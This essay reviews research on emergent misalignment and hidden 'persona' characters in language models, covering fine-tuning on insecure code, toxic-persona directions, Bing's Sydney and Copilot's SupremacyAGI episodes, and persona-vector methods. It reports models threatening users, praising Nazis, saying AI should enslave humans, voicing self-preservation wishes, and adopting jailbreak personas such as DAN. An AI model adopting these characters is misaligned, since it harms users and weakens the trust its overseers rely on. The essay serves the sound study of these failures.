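Emergent misalignment did much to persuade people of the selection account. In *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) described fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned security. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored each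 answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar check removed incoherent answers.

The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, or praise for Nazi ideology. The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

Betley and colleagues trained three comparison models, and none of them misbehaved in this way. One learned from secure code. Another learned to comply with harmful requests, and it did, but it didn't give malicious answers unprompted. The insecure-code model typically still refused openly harmful requests, so fine-tuning had not simply removed its refusals. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance for teaching. The flaws were identical, so they can't cause the effect on their own.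 They implied something different about the writer, because someone who writes flawed code on request is being helpful, while someone who slips it in unasked may be malicious.

The selection account explains this result, but perhaps too easily. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay by Marks and colleagues, one reader objected that the account could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so a model that stayed pleasant after the training would also have fit the account. The reply was that the flaws in these examples look deliberate, and that other results are harder to explain both ways. For example, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. The reader granted that this result was harder to explain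 away.

Under the formula, the base rate of malice matters less than the reader thought. Suppose that one in a thousand writers of insecure code is malicious, and that a malicious writer is three times as likely as a careless one to produce a given flawed answer. Because the same character wrote all the examples, each one triples the odds of malice, which reach about 2 to 1 after seven examples. With 6,000 examples, the starting odds hardly matter. But the result depends on whether some careless character would write flawed code just as consistently, and the account doesn't specify how probable such a character is. So it was reasonable for the reader to ask for predictions made in advance.

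Betley and colleagues also produced the effect by fine-tuning models on number sequences. They instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue 14,927 sequences, and removed the instruction before fine-tuning. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had a format like that of the training data. The numbers seem much more likely to have evoked a bad character the model had already learned than to have taught it one from nothing.

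The most direct evidence against the counterpart explanation comes from a base model. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on the same insecure code. Because it responded to every question with code, they put the questions inside a small web application and had it complete the code. It often gave misaligned answers, more often than its assistant version did. Its developers had not yet trained it to act as an assistant, so the misbehaviour can't have required the reverse of a trained persona. The exact rates are less reliable, because insecure code and malice are hard to separate here. One answer was a script that made a web page display "join my cult", which is arguably both insecure and malicious.

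Wang and colleagues at OpenAI obtained a related result with a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on bad advice made it misaligned about as often as the ordinary version. If training a model to be harmless created a harmful counterpart, one might expect the ordinary version to be easier to corrupt. But the comparison is limited because both versions had been trained to be helpful.

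### Finding the character inside GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to look for what had changed inside the model. This second network learns to express activations as a sum of a few components from a large set. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's base model because they suspected that the relevant representations form during pretraining. They then narrowed down its roughly two million components in two steps.

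The researchers first ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 components whose activity had risen most. A component can become more active without affecting behaviour, so they steered the original model with each of the 1,000, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. Adding any one of ten components to the original model's activations made it misaligned, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced the misalignment.

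The strongest component was the "toxic persona", which also became active when users tried to jailbreak the model by giving it a new character. The web text that activated it most included a passage in which wartime airmen laugh about strafing a crowd and one in which a character in Harry Potter fan fiction schemes to force Harry to marry her. Steering toward the component made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, though steering strong enough to cause misalignment sometimes produced incoherent or abruptly ending answers. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), steering the other way almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but reduced it less completely in one trained on bad legal information.

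These characters are unpleasant in many different ways, and little about them suggests an inverted chatbot. Most of the other nine components concerned sarcasm, satire or fiction. The closest to an inversion, which Wang and colleagues labelled "what not to do", responded to sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense. Such text is common online, for example in joke guides to ruining a dinner party, and it reverses ordinary good advice rather than the traits of an assistant.

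Experiments with reinforcement learning strengthen the case that the bad characters already existed. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model sees complete bad answers written by another model, and these might carry traces of a malicious style. Wang and colleagues instead had OpenAI's o3-mini write its own answers and rewarded it for incorrect ones. The model received only a score for each answer, which contains far less information than a page of text, but it still became broadly misaligned. Since so little information was enough to bring out a bad character, that character was probably already easy for the model to reach.

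In their written reasoning, the misaligned versions of o3-mini sometimes named the character they were playing, such as "bad boy", DAN or "AntiGPT". AntiGPT sounds like the counterpart that Nardo predicted, but DAN came from a jailbreak, and AntiGPT probably did too. A model could have learned about an "opposite of ChatGPT" by reading about it, as it learned about Cruella De Vil.

Wang and colleagues' method could easily miss a component created by later training, because an autoencoder trained on a base model's activations is suited to finding components that the base model uses. Marks and colleagues raise a similar concern about interpretability research in general, since components from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret. They cite studies that did find components specific to chat models, many of them concerned with behaviour such as refusing requests, although in one comparison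 these made up less than 1% of the total. A counterpart created by assistant training could be among these chat-specific components. Wang and colleagues therefore have good evidence that a character learned in pretraining can drive emergent misalignment, but little evidence that later training creates no new ones.

The pattern extends beyond OpenAI's models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Components for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation strengthened, while those for safety and for being an assistant weakened. Steering with a single component produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also tested whether ordinary human writing can cause emergent misalignment, and found that related subject matter alone was not enough.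 The structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of a language model, also mattered. So even if the character comes from villains in human writing, training a model on more writing about them may not be enough to bring it out.

### Tests on a base model

Testing whether such a character predates the assistant requires examining a base model directly. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) did so in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, using Qwen2.5, mostly in its 32-billion-parameter version. They fine-tuned the base model and its assistant version on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, and asked the same eight questions. The assistant version gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, far less often than GPT-4o. Even this rate required low-rank fine-tuning, a method that uses less compute and can change the weights only in a few directions. They then computed a persona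 direction in the usual way, from misaligned and aligned answers.

Their first test was whether the direction was readable in the base model. It separated misaligned from aligned answers with an AUC of about 0.89, meaning that a random misaligned answer lies further along the direction than a random aligned one about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Directions from four separately trained models gave 0.84 to 0.93, and shuffling the labels reduced the AUC to chance. Assistant training therefore can't have created the distinction. But a base model has been trained on a lot of hostile and friendly text, so its activations would be expected to differ between the two. The test shows that the base model can recognise the character, but not that it is inclined to play it.

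Drake and Eberstadt use "pre-existing" to mean only that the direction was there before assistant training. They note that it need not come from human writing, because pretraining text now includes material written by earlier chatbots.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) raises a further problem of timing. Researchers often find the direction by comparing a misaligned model with the model it came from, but a direction chosen after harmful fine-tuning is weak evidence about what existed earlier. The paper also describes better evidence from Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), who extracted persona directions from a model that had completed only a small fraction of its pretraining, long before there was any assistant. Those directions still steered the finished chat model.

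Drake and Eberstadt also tested a rival explanation that does not assume a bad character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the misbehaviour to fine-tuning wearing away the assistant's good behaviour and exposing whatever was there before. If so, a model's activations should move back toward those of the base model, and the misbehaviour should follow. Fine-tuning did move the assistant versions back, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80 between the change in activations and the direction from base model to assistant. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite.) But the models trained on safe code moved back just as far and stayed well behaved, so this movement was not enough to cause the misbehaviour. Only low-rank fine-tuning on insecure code also moved the activations along the persona direction, with cosines of 0.11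 to 0.15.

### Transplanting and removing the direction

The evidence so far is compatible with a direction that accompanies misbehaviour without causing it. To test for causation, Drake and Eberstadt took the direction from one model and added it to the activations of another that shared only its pretraining. They averaged three such transplants, each using a direction from a separately trained model, and 2.83% of the answers were misaligned. Random directions of the same size gave about 1.1%. They had to leave out a fourth model because it had produced only one misaligned answer, too few to compute a direction from. They also ran two larger experiments, which give these counts of misaligned answers out of 2,000:

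| Model receiving the direction | No change | Random direction | Persona direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11 | 18 | 71 |
| Model fine-tuned on safe code | 3 | 1 | 67 |

The recipients had never seen the insecure code, so their misbehaviour can't be a side effect of training on it. Random directions of the same size did not have the same effect, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain it. A sentiment direction of that size gave 0.38% in the base model, so a general shift in mood isn't the explanation either. The direction added to the model fine-tuned on safe code came from a misaligned base model, so a direction derived without any assistant training could still cause misbehaviour in another model. The effect is small, however, as fewer than 4% of answers were misaligned even with the direction added.

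Drake and Eberstadt's conclusion that the base model represents the character but can't express it coherently is doubtful. They base it on the finding that steering the model along the direction mostly damaged its text, and they give it as their reason for using a different model as the recipient. But the base model is the recipient in the first row of the table, and the 71 answers include only responses that were both coherent and misaligned. In a later run with recalibrated strengths, the base model again expressed the character, while two models with assistant training resisted it. The strength may explain the conflicting results, since coherence in the transplants collapsed when the direction was too strong. If the later run is right, assistant training made this bad character harder to bring out, which would be the reverse of a Waluigi effect, but the run had only 400 answers per condition.

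The opposite experiment, ablation, removes the direction from the activations by replacing the activations h with h − (h·v)v, where v is the direction scaled to length one. The insecure-code models misbehaved too rarely for this test, so Drake and Eberstadt used a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 21% of the time. Removing its own persona direction from a band of later layers cut the rate to 10%, with no loss of coherence, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. So the direction helps cause the misbehaviour, although about half of the misaligned answers remained. Removing the direction at every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

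### More than one bad character

Drake and Eberstadt also removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, but the misbehaviour remained. Removing it should have helped if both kinds of training had brought out the same character. They therefore compared the directions from four kinds of harmful data, adding risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

A plain cosine exaggerates the similarity between such directions. Activations vary much more along some directions than others whatever the text is about, and two persona directions can look alike only because both lean toward these. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. The correction matters a great deal, because the cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. These are the whitened cosines, measured in the base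 model:

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Medical | | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Financial | | | 0.04 |

All six cosines exceed what Drake and Eberstadt found for unrelated directions, so the characters have something in common. But the share of one direction that lies along the other, which is the square of the cosine, is only about 7% even for code and medicine. Noisy measurement doesn't explain the low figures, because when they repeated the insecure-code training from different random starting points, the resulting directions had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another.

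A single evil character is therefore too simple an explanation. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest several characters, since steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona led it to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while steering it toward a satire component did increase the errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any one component. This fits the selection account easily, as a stock of characters should include more than one bad one. Another of Drake and Eberstadt's measurements is harder to reconcile with that account. The whitened cosine between the persona directions from the base and assistant versions was only 0.31, and one would expect a closer match if assistant training had left the bad character untouched. That training may have altered the character, though the difference doesn't show that it made the character more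 like the assistant's opposite.

Changing a model's pretraining text should also change the characters available to it, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers filtered discussion of AI out of one model's pretraining text and added accounts of well-behaved AIs to another's. Both models behaved better, but after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, they became misaligned like the others, and no version was consistently more resistant. This counts against the idea that stories about evil AIs are the main source of the bad character, but not against human villains as the source, because the filtering only targeted writing about AI.

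*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a more controlled test in an artificial world, where researchers set the share of pretraining data that showed the misaligned way of doing each task. For an easy task, the share had little effect on how far misalignment spread after fine-tuning. For a harder one, the spread depended on the model having seen the misaligned version in pretraining. That fits the selection account, at least for behaviour that is hard to learn from scratch. But the lowest share they tested was 32.5%, so every model had seen some misaligned data.

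None of these experiments found a mirror image of the assistant, and most could hardly have distinguished one from a stock villain. Apart from the Terminator model, they started from either a base model or an ordinary assistant that is kind, honest and law-abiding. The opposite of that assistant is cruel, dishonest and criminal, as a stock villain is. Drake and Eberstadt's direction separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, so it would be much the same whether a mirror image or a stock villain had written the misaligned answers. If the assistant had also disliked croissants, and training on insecure code had led it to praise them, a stock villain would have been an unlikely explanation.

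## The view that the opposite is only role-play on request

If a chatbot turns cruel only when its user has in effect asked for a cruel character, it hardly matters whether that character is the opposite of the chatbot's usual persona or a stock villain. A model that can write any character can write the opposite of its own. On this view, the reversal comes from the prompt, and the persona provides only a description for the user to reverse.

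Shanahan and colleagues gave the view its usual form. In their account, hidden text at the start of a chatbot's conversations sets the scene and briefly describes the chatbot's role. The conversation can extend or overwrite that description, so a user can lead the chatbot into a very different role without meaning to. The available roles come from the training text. When a conversation starts to resemble a love triangle, the model writes the rejected lover, and when it resembles science fiction about a threatened AI, the model writes an AI that fights back. Shanahan and colleagues find the view only somewhat reassuring, because a user tricked into sending money by a role-playing chatbot has still lost the money. Keeling and Street, who allow that such characters can have real mental states, would also object to the "only" in "only role-play".

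In *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) defend a newer version of this view. They read long conversations as literary critics would and describe a pattern they call affirmative narration. Performers in improvised theatre follow a "yes, and" rule, accepting what a partner offers and adding to it. Roine and colleagues argue that chatbots do the same without a human partner's resistance, so each reply confirms the user's last suggestion and goes a little further. One of their examples is the best-known case of a chatbot that seemed to have a second self.

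### Sydney and the shadow self

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the *New York Times*, spent two hours talking to the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, and the paper published the transcript. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free and alive, and later that it loved Roose and that he should leave his wife. Roose's account, reprinted in the Irish Times as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), described a split personality. He likened one side, which he named Search Bing, to a cheerful librarian and the other, Sydney, to a moody teenager.

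The name Sydney is weak evidence of a second character, because Microsoft had given it to the ordinary Bing persona. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) reproduces part of the leaked system prompt, which describes a Bing search service "whose codename is Sydney" and includes a rule against disclosing the name.

Roose's questions assumed an inner life almost from the start. The chatbot first introduced itself as a mode of Bing search and declined to reveal its code name. Roose asked how it felt about its rules and what new ability it would like. According to Roine and colleagues, the replies became emotional and almost childlike after four such questions, and included a wish to see the northern lights. Roose then explained Carl Jung's idea of the shadow self, the part of a person that holds their hidden and darkest desires, and prodded the chatbot to describe its own. The chatbot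 replied that if it had a shadow self, that self would be tired of its rules and would want to be powerful and alive.

Jung's shadow is very close to a counterpart. Asking a polite, rule-bound chatbot for its shadow is asking for something rude and lawless, so the model could answer without having any such character beforehand. Other passages owed less to the questions:

| Passage | What Roose had already supplied | What the chatbot added |
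|---|---|---|
| Wish to be free and alive | A hidden self with dark desires | Its particular grievances, such as its rules and the Bing team |
| Hacking and misinformation | The idea that destructive acts would fulfil the shadow self | The choice of acts |
| A deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes | Freedom to imagine any act, however extreme | The two acts |
| Ways to harm people | The suggestion that its makers feared it would grow too powerful and betray them | Three methods |
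| Declaration of love | "i trust you and i like you!" | Love, the secret name, and later the claim that Roose was unhappily married |

Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, put numbers on Roose's side of the conversation. For each of his messages u, they used the open model Llama 2 7B to estimate

−log p(u | the conversation so far),

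which is large when a message is hard to guess from what came before. The value jumped when Roose first mentioned the shadow self, when he asked the chatbot to embrace it, and when he encouraged it to imagine destructive acts. New material was therefore coming from Roose at the points where the conversation darkened. But the measure covers only his messages, so it can't show how far they determined the replies. That would take the chatbot's own probabilities:

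log p(reply | conversation) − log p(reply | conversation without the question).

A large difference would mean the question had produced the reply, and one near zero would mean the reply was likely anyway. Only someone with access to the model could calculate the difference.

The chatbot's declaration of love fits the role-play view least well. Roose thought it came "out of nowhere". Roine and colleagues point out that he had just told the chatbot he trusted and liked it, but he said so because it had asked, so the chatbot was at least as responsible as he was for the turn to romance. Roose then wrote that he was happily married and tried to change the subject, without success. *'I want to be alive 😈'* (Pringle, 2023) recounts that the chatbot had already accused him of manipulating it with his questions, which is hard to describe as affirmation.

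Roose asked the chatbot to switch back to search mode and help him buy a rake. Roine and colleagues treat this as the end of the episode, because the chatbot returned to its professional style. By Roose's account, though, the love talk resumed after the advice on rakes, and in its last message of the night the chatbot asked whether he believed, trusted and liked it. Nardo took this kind of persistence as a sign of an attractor. The role-play view has a simpler explanation. An hour of love talk was still in the text the model was continuing, and asking about a rake didn't remove it. Roose noted that he could have cleared the conversation and started again, but he didn't, so the transcript can't show whether any of the character would have remained after a restart.

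Animal researchers have also had to check whether a questioner cued an impressive response. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute recall the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who hoped in the 1970s to show that a chimpanzee named Nim could learn sign language. When Terrace reviewed the videos, he found that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI misbehaviour likewise relies too much on striking anecdotes and too little on control conditions. Their criticism also applies to sceptical readings of Sydney. Roine and colleagues find a plausible cue before each change of tone, but two hours of leading questions will nearly always contain one, and they have no control conversation in which Roose doesn't mention Jung.

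### Hostility without a request

Other people got hostile replies from Bing with much less effort. The Ringer (2023) discussed an exchange in which a user asked where the film *Avatar 2* was showing and the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022. When the user corrected it, it called the user "wrong, confused, and rude" and demanded an apology. Such exchanges come from users' own posts, and The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* notes that the *Washington Post* couldn't verify them independently. *Bing Unbound* lists others. One user tweeted that he had tried to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions, and it threatened to ruin his chances of getting a job. When another pointed out that it couldn't remember past conversations, it asked why it had to be Bing Search. These replies weren't imitations of Roose's article, since Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant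 and doomed’*, reports that Sydney was unsettling users months before the article appeared.

None of these users had described a dark character. Affirmative narration can't explain the *Avatar* exchange, in which the chatbot rejected what the user offered. Shanahan and colleagues' version explains it better, because arguments in online text often get worse, and a model that continues one may well write an angry reply. Microsoft gave a similar explanation. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*, the company thought that very long sessions confused the model and that it sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions. But the user in the *Avatar* exchange had only disagreed with the chatbot, which introduced the anger itself.

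People who hold this view need to say what counts as a request. If all the earlier text counts, the view can't be proved wrong, because everything a language model writes depends on the text before it. The testable version is that when a hostile character appears, the user's words specified it, or at least made it much more likely than neutral wording would have.

In the SupremacyAGI episode of February 2024, the user's message to Copilot contained the name, the duty of worship and a wish to be "equals and friends". A typical reply, quoted by Understanding AI, reversed the wish almost word for word, stating that Copilot was neither the user's equal nor a friend. Copilot mainly added threats of torture and death when users pushed back, which one would expect from the tyrant the message had described. *Microsoft Copilot has alternate ‘god-like’ persona* reports that Microsoft called the prompt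 "an exploit, not a feature". The user hadn't asked Copilot to pretend, only stated a false premise as fact. A good control would be a message complaining about the new name "Captain Copilot" and a legal duty to listen to sea stories. If Copilot became a sea captain just as readily, its politeness would not explain why it became a tyrant.

One exchange with Copilot is harder to explain as role-play on request. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) describes a user who reported having post-traumatic stress disorder and asked Copilot not to use emojis because they would cause "extreme pain". Copilot used one, apologised, did it three more times, and wrote that it didn't care whether the user lived or died. Microsoft attributed the disturbing replies posted on social media to prompts that users had crafted to get past its safety systems.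 Colin Fraser, a data scientist who had posted another of these replies, denied using any trick.

The role-play view can still offer an explanation for the emoji case. Copilot may have added emojis out of habit. After the first one, the text showed an assistant hurting someone who had begged it not to, and each further emoji made cruelty a better explanation than carelessness. On this account, the model was playing a cruel character that it inferred from its own mistakes. The user had described high stakes but had not introduced such a character.

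### What the view predicts

The view predicts that a hostile character will appear more often the more explicitly a prompt describes it, and that changing the description will change the character. SupremacyAGI and the shadow monologue fit this well, while the *Avatar* and emoji cases don't. A prompt can also request a character implicitly, because a name can evoke what the model has read about it. *AI Gossip* (2025) reports that after Roose's article, people sent him screenshots of chatbots, some with no connection to Bing, that turned hostile when asked how they felt about him. One ended its reply with "I hate Kevin Roose". The question invited an opinion, but the hatred probably came from text about Sydney. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* uses this effect deliberately, collecting fairy tales from 12 models, some of which had only "You are Sydney" as a system prompt.

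The view also predicts that unrelated characters will appear as readily as the persona's opposite. An assistant trained to dislike croissants should be no easier to turn into a croissant lover than into someone who hates tea. A test with hostile characters has to compare equally unpleasant ones, because safety training seems to make models worse at portraying villains in general. The characters that models portrayed least well in Yi and colleagues' tests included Kate from *East of Eden*, who is cruel and manipulative but not an obvious opposite of a chatbot's persona.

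There is some evidence that long conversations can drift toward characters that aren't the assistant's opposite. Roine and colleagues discuss Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who came to believe in 2025, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He named the chatbot Lawrence because it reminded him of a British butler. When Brooks had doubts, the chatbot moved from a story about a lone inventor to a thriller about broken encryption and then to a conspiracy. Lawrence was harmful, but it was an exaggeration of the helpful assistant rather than its opposite.

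Finally, if this view is right, the hostile character should disappear when the framing does. If a change of subject should be enough, Roose's conversation counts against the view, because the character returned after he asked about rakes. Lawrence gave way more easily, conceding that much of its work with Brooks was "simulated" once he confronted it with another chatbot's verdict. A more reasonable version of the prediction is that nothing carries over once the user clears the conversation. This is also a more useful test, because a character that returned in fresh conversations with neutral prompts could not be a product of the earlier framing. Whether a model internally treats a character's claims as true while playing it is a separate question.

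### Villains that come from fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is the most serious difficulty for the view, because it appears in fresh conversations with people who never asked for a villain. Shanahan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how fine-tuning affects their account. They also cite Perez and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning from human ratings sometimes made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. A model's ability to write any character doesn't explain why training would make one character more common.

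The best answer is that the fine-tuning examples act as the request. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained models on examples with an added instruction that explicitly asked for the unwanted trait, then tested them without the instruction. These models showed the trait much less than models trained on the same examples without the instruction. In a simple demonstration, the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction said to speak Spanish, the model answered in capitals at test time, but in English.

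Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which weakens the pressure on the model to change its general behavior. As a simplified example, suppose the probability p that a model gives a flawed answer is 1% under a neutral prompt and 60% when it is told to write that answer. In standard training, the push to raise the answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.40 with it. The same reasoning explains why Betley and colleagues' model stayed well behaved when the users in its training data had asked for insecure code.

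This answer preserves part of the view. The bad character still comes from what people showed the model, and the persona plays no role in producing it. But the trainers made the request, not the users who later meet the character. Ending a conversation doesn't remove the character, because the request is now part of the model's weights. The view is then hard to distinguish from Marks and colleagues' selection account.

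*Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises a further problem for this view. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example. Earlier work had found that training with such a prompt reduces misbehaviour in standard tests. But the model still gave some misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". If it had only learned to be bad on request, it should have behaved well when asked to be honest.

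Someone who believes in the Waluigi effect might take this as evidence that describing a virtue brings out the opposite vice. The model may instead have learned to misbehave after any prompt that begins with "You are a" and describes an assistant, as both prompts do. A harmless prompt about something other than virtue, such as "You are a brief, informal assistant", would help to distinguish these explanations. If it brought out just as much misbehaviour, the mention of honesty would not have been the cause.

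## Is the opposite in the model, or in the way it is measured?

Many findings about hidden characters rest on persona directions, which researchers compute by subtracting one set of activations from another. Reversing the subtraction reverses the direction, so a model with a direction for kindness also has the opposite direction, whatever it has learned about cruelty. Finding a direction for the opposite character is therefore evidence that the model encodes that character only if the measurement could have failed to find one, and the usual method makes that unlikely.

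### How to make a persona vector

The usual method comes from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a persona direction that also has a length. The researcher supplies only the name of a trait, such as "evil", and a short description. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied the method to human personality traits and set out its steps:

1. A capable language model writes five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The same model writes forty questions likely to bring the trait out, along with instructions for scoring the answers.
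2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. Half of the questions go into building the vector and the other half into testing it.
3. Another model scores each answer from 0 (no sign of the trait) to 100 (a strong showing), which lets researchers discard answers that ignored their prompt.
4. The researchers subtract the average activations as for any persona direction, using the answers that show the trait and those that don't. They repeat this at several layers and keep the vector from the layer where steering works best.

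Anthropic tested the method on two small open models, mainly for evil, sycophancy (insincere agreement) and making up facts. Steering with the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts. The vector also became active just before a model gave an evil answer, so it can serve as a warning.

The discouraging prompts cause the difficulty. For their map of 240 traits, Lu and colleagues asked for prompts that tell the model to "avoid the given trait and instead exhibit the opposing behavior". In their example for impoliteness, one prompt calls for harsh answers and the other for polite, respectful ones. The impolite vector is the average of the harsh answers minus the average of the polite ones. Using the same prompts to build a politeness vector would give the same numbers with the signs reversed, whatever the model.

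Some researchers build a single vector for both ends of a trait. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) averaged activations separately over 5,000 texts high in a trait and 5,000 low in it, then subtracted one average from the other. A model low in the trait is then, by definition, one steered along the negative of that vector. To find out which direction raised the trait, they steered slightly both ways and checked the results against labelled examples.

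Contrasting two groups of answers to the same questions cancels what the groups share, such as the topic and the language, and leaves a cleaner vector for steering or monitoring. But it can't show whether a model links kindness to cruelty, because the researcher has already linked the two by contrasting them.

### Measuring from the default

The solution is to measure each character separately, relative to a baseline that is neither character. For example, if activations had only two dimensions, the default assistant could be at (0, 0), a kind character at (1, 0) and a cruel one at (−0.2, 1).

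| Starting point | Kind vector | Cruel vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default assistant | (1, 0) | (−0.2, 1) | −0.20 |
| Each other | (1.2, −1) | (−1.2, 1) | −1 |

The first cosine is (1 × −0.2 + 0 × 1) / (1 × √1.04), or about −0.20. The cruel character is therefore slightly unkind relative to the default, but differs from it mostly in some other way. Subtracting each character from the other gives exactly opposite directions, wherever the two characters are.

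The choice also matters for steering. Subtracting the kind vector from the default gives (−1, 0), which is 1.28 units from the cruel character. The default was 1.02 units away, so the subtraction moves the model further from the cruel character.

A cosine of −0.20 means little without others to compare it with. If a pirate sits at (−0.3, 0.9), its cosine with the kind character is −0.32, so by this measure the pirate is more opposed to the kind character than the cruel character is. An experimenter would need the cosines of many unrelated characters with the kind one before calling any character its opposite.

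Measuring from the default can also be misleading, because a model departs from its usual manner when it plays any character, and all characters share that departure. If a third coordinate represents it, the kind character is at (1, 0, 1), the cruel one is at (−0.2, 1, 1) and the default is still at zero. Their cosine is now +0.40, although the relation between kindness and cruelty hasn't changed. Measuring from a bland character that the model also plays on request, at (0, 0, 1), brings the cosine back to −0.20.

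A worse problem arises when the persona is the default. If the assistant is at (0.95, 0), the vector from it to the kind character is only 0.05 long, and an error of 0.05 in the other coordinate would turn that vector by 45 degrees. For a trained persona such as the croissant-disliking assistant, a better starting point is the same model before that training.

### Opposed traits in PERSONA

Feng and colleagues make the clearest published claim that a model's activations contain opposites. They used the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology, and built a separate vector for each of the ten ends, such as outgoing and solitary. In Qwen2.5 7B, the vectors for the two ends of a dimension had strongly negative cosine similarities, which they describe as "confirming their antithetical nature".

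Their prompts suggest that the method forced this result. They print the prompts for "consistent", the end of the openness dimension marked by a preference for routine and tradition. The encouraging prompt asks for established methods and forbids innovative ideas, and the discouraging prompt does the reverse. The other end of the dimension is "inventive", so the vector for "consistent" was already "consistent" minus "inventive". If the prompts for "inventive" reversed these instructions, as the method implies, the two vectors had to come out nearly opposite. Only differences in wording and questions would have kept the cosine from reaching −1.

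Three other cosines that Feng and colleagues report fit this explanation. Calm and dependable have a cosine of 0.75, calm and careless −0.71, and nervous and careless 0.60. If nervous were exactly minus calm, and careless exactly minus dependable, all three would have the same size. Their sizes are nearly the same, so they are largely one finding counted three times. They also show that a strongly negative cosine doesn't identify the opposite people would name, since few would call "careless" the opposite of "calm".

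The steering results are less symmetrical. These are scores out of 100 for how strongly the answers showed each trait:

| Trait | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Twice the vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 69 | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| Careless | 1 | 3 | 84 | 96 |
| Calm | 55 | 96 | 97 | 96 |
| Nervous | 7 | 13 | 46 | 97 |
| Compassionate | 72 | 91 | 96 | 97 |
| Self-interested | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

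If the dependable and careless vectors were exact negatives, subtracting one would have the same effect as adding the other. But adding the careless vector made the answers very careless, while subtracting the dependable one left them fairly dependable. So the vectors must have different lengths, not point in exactly opposite directions, or both. For compassion, neither operation produced a selfish character.

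Feng and colleagues attribute the weak effect on self-interest to safety training, which they say blocks antisocial traits. Elsewhere they report that steering Llama 3 8B toward the same end of the dimension scored 4.75 out of 5, and they take this as a sign that steering can overcome safety training. The models, questions and scales all differed, so both results may be right. One can therefore infer little about a hidden character from a single trait that steers badly in a single model.

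### Why steering works better in one direction

A modest push makes a very dependable model careless. The limits of the scale are a simpler explanation for this than the Waluigi effect, which would mean the opposite trait was already latent. A trait that starts at 94 out of 100 can gain at most 6 points, while one that starts at 3 can gain 97.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) studied this pattern across 53 traits in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It classed a trait as natural if the model scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if the model scored below 70 without steering and steering added at least 10 points. The remaining traits were classed as intractable, either because their scores started low and stayed there or because the method produced no usable vector.

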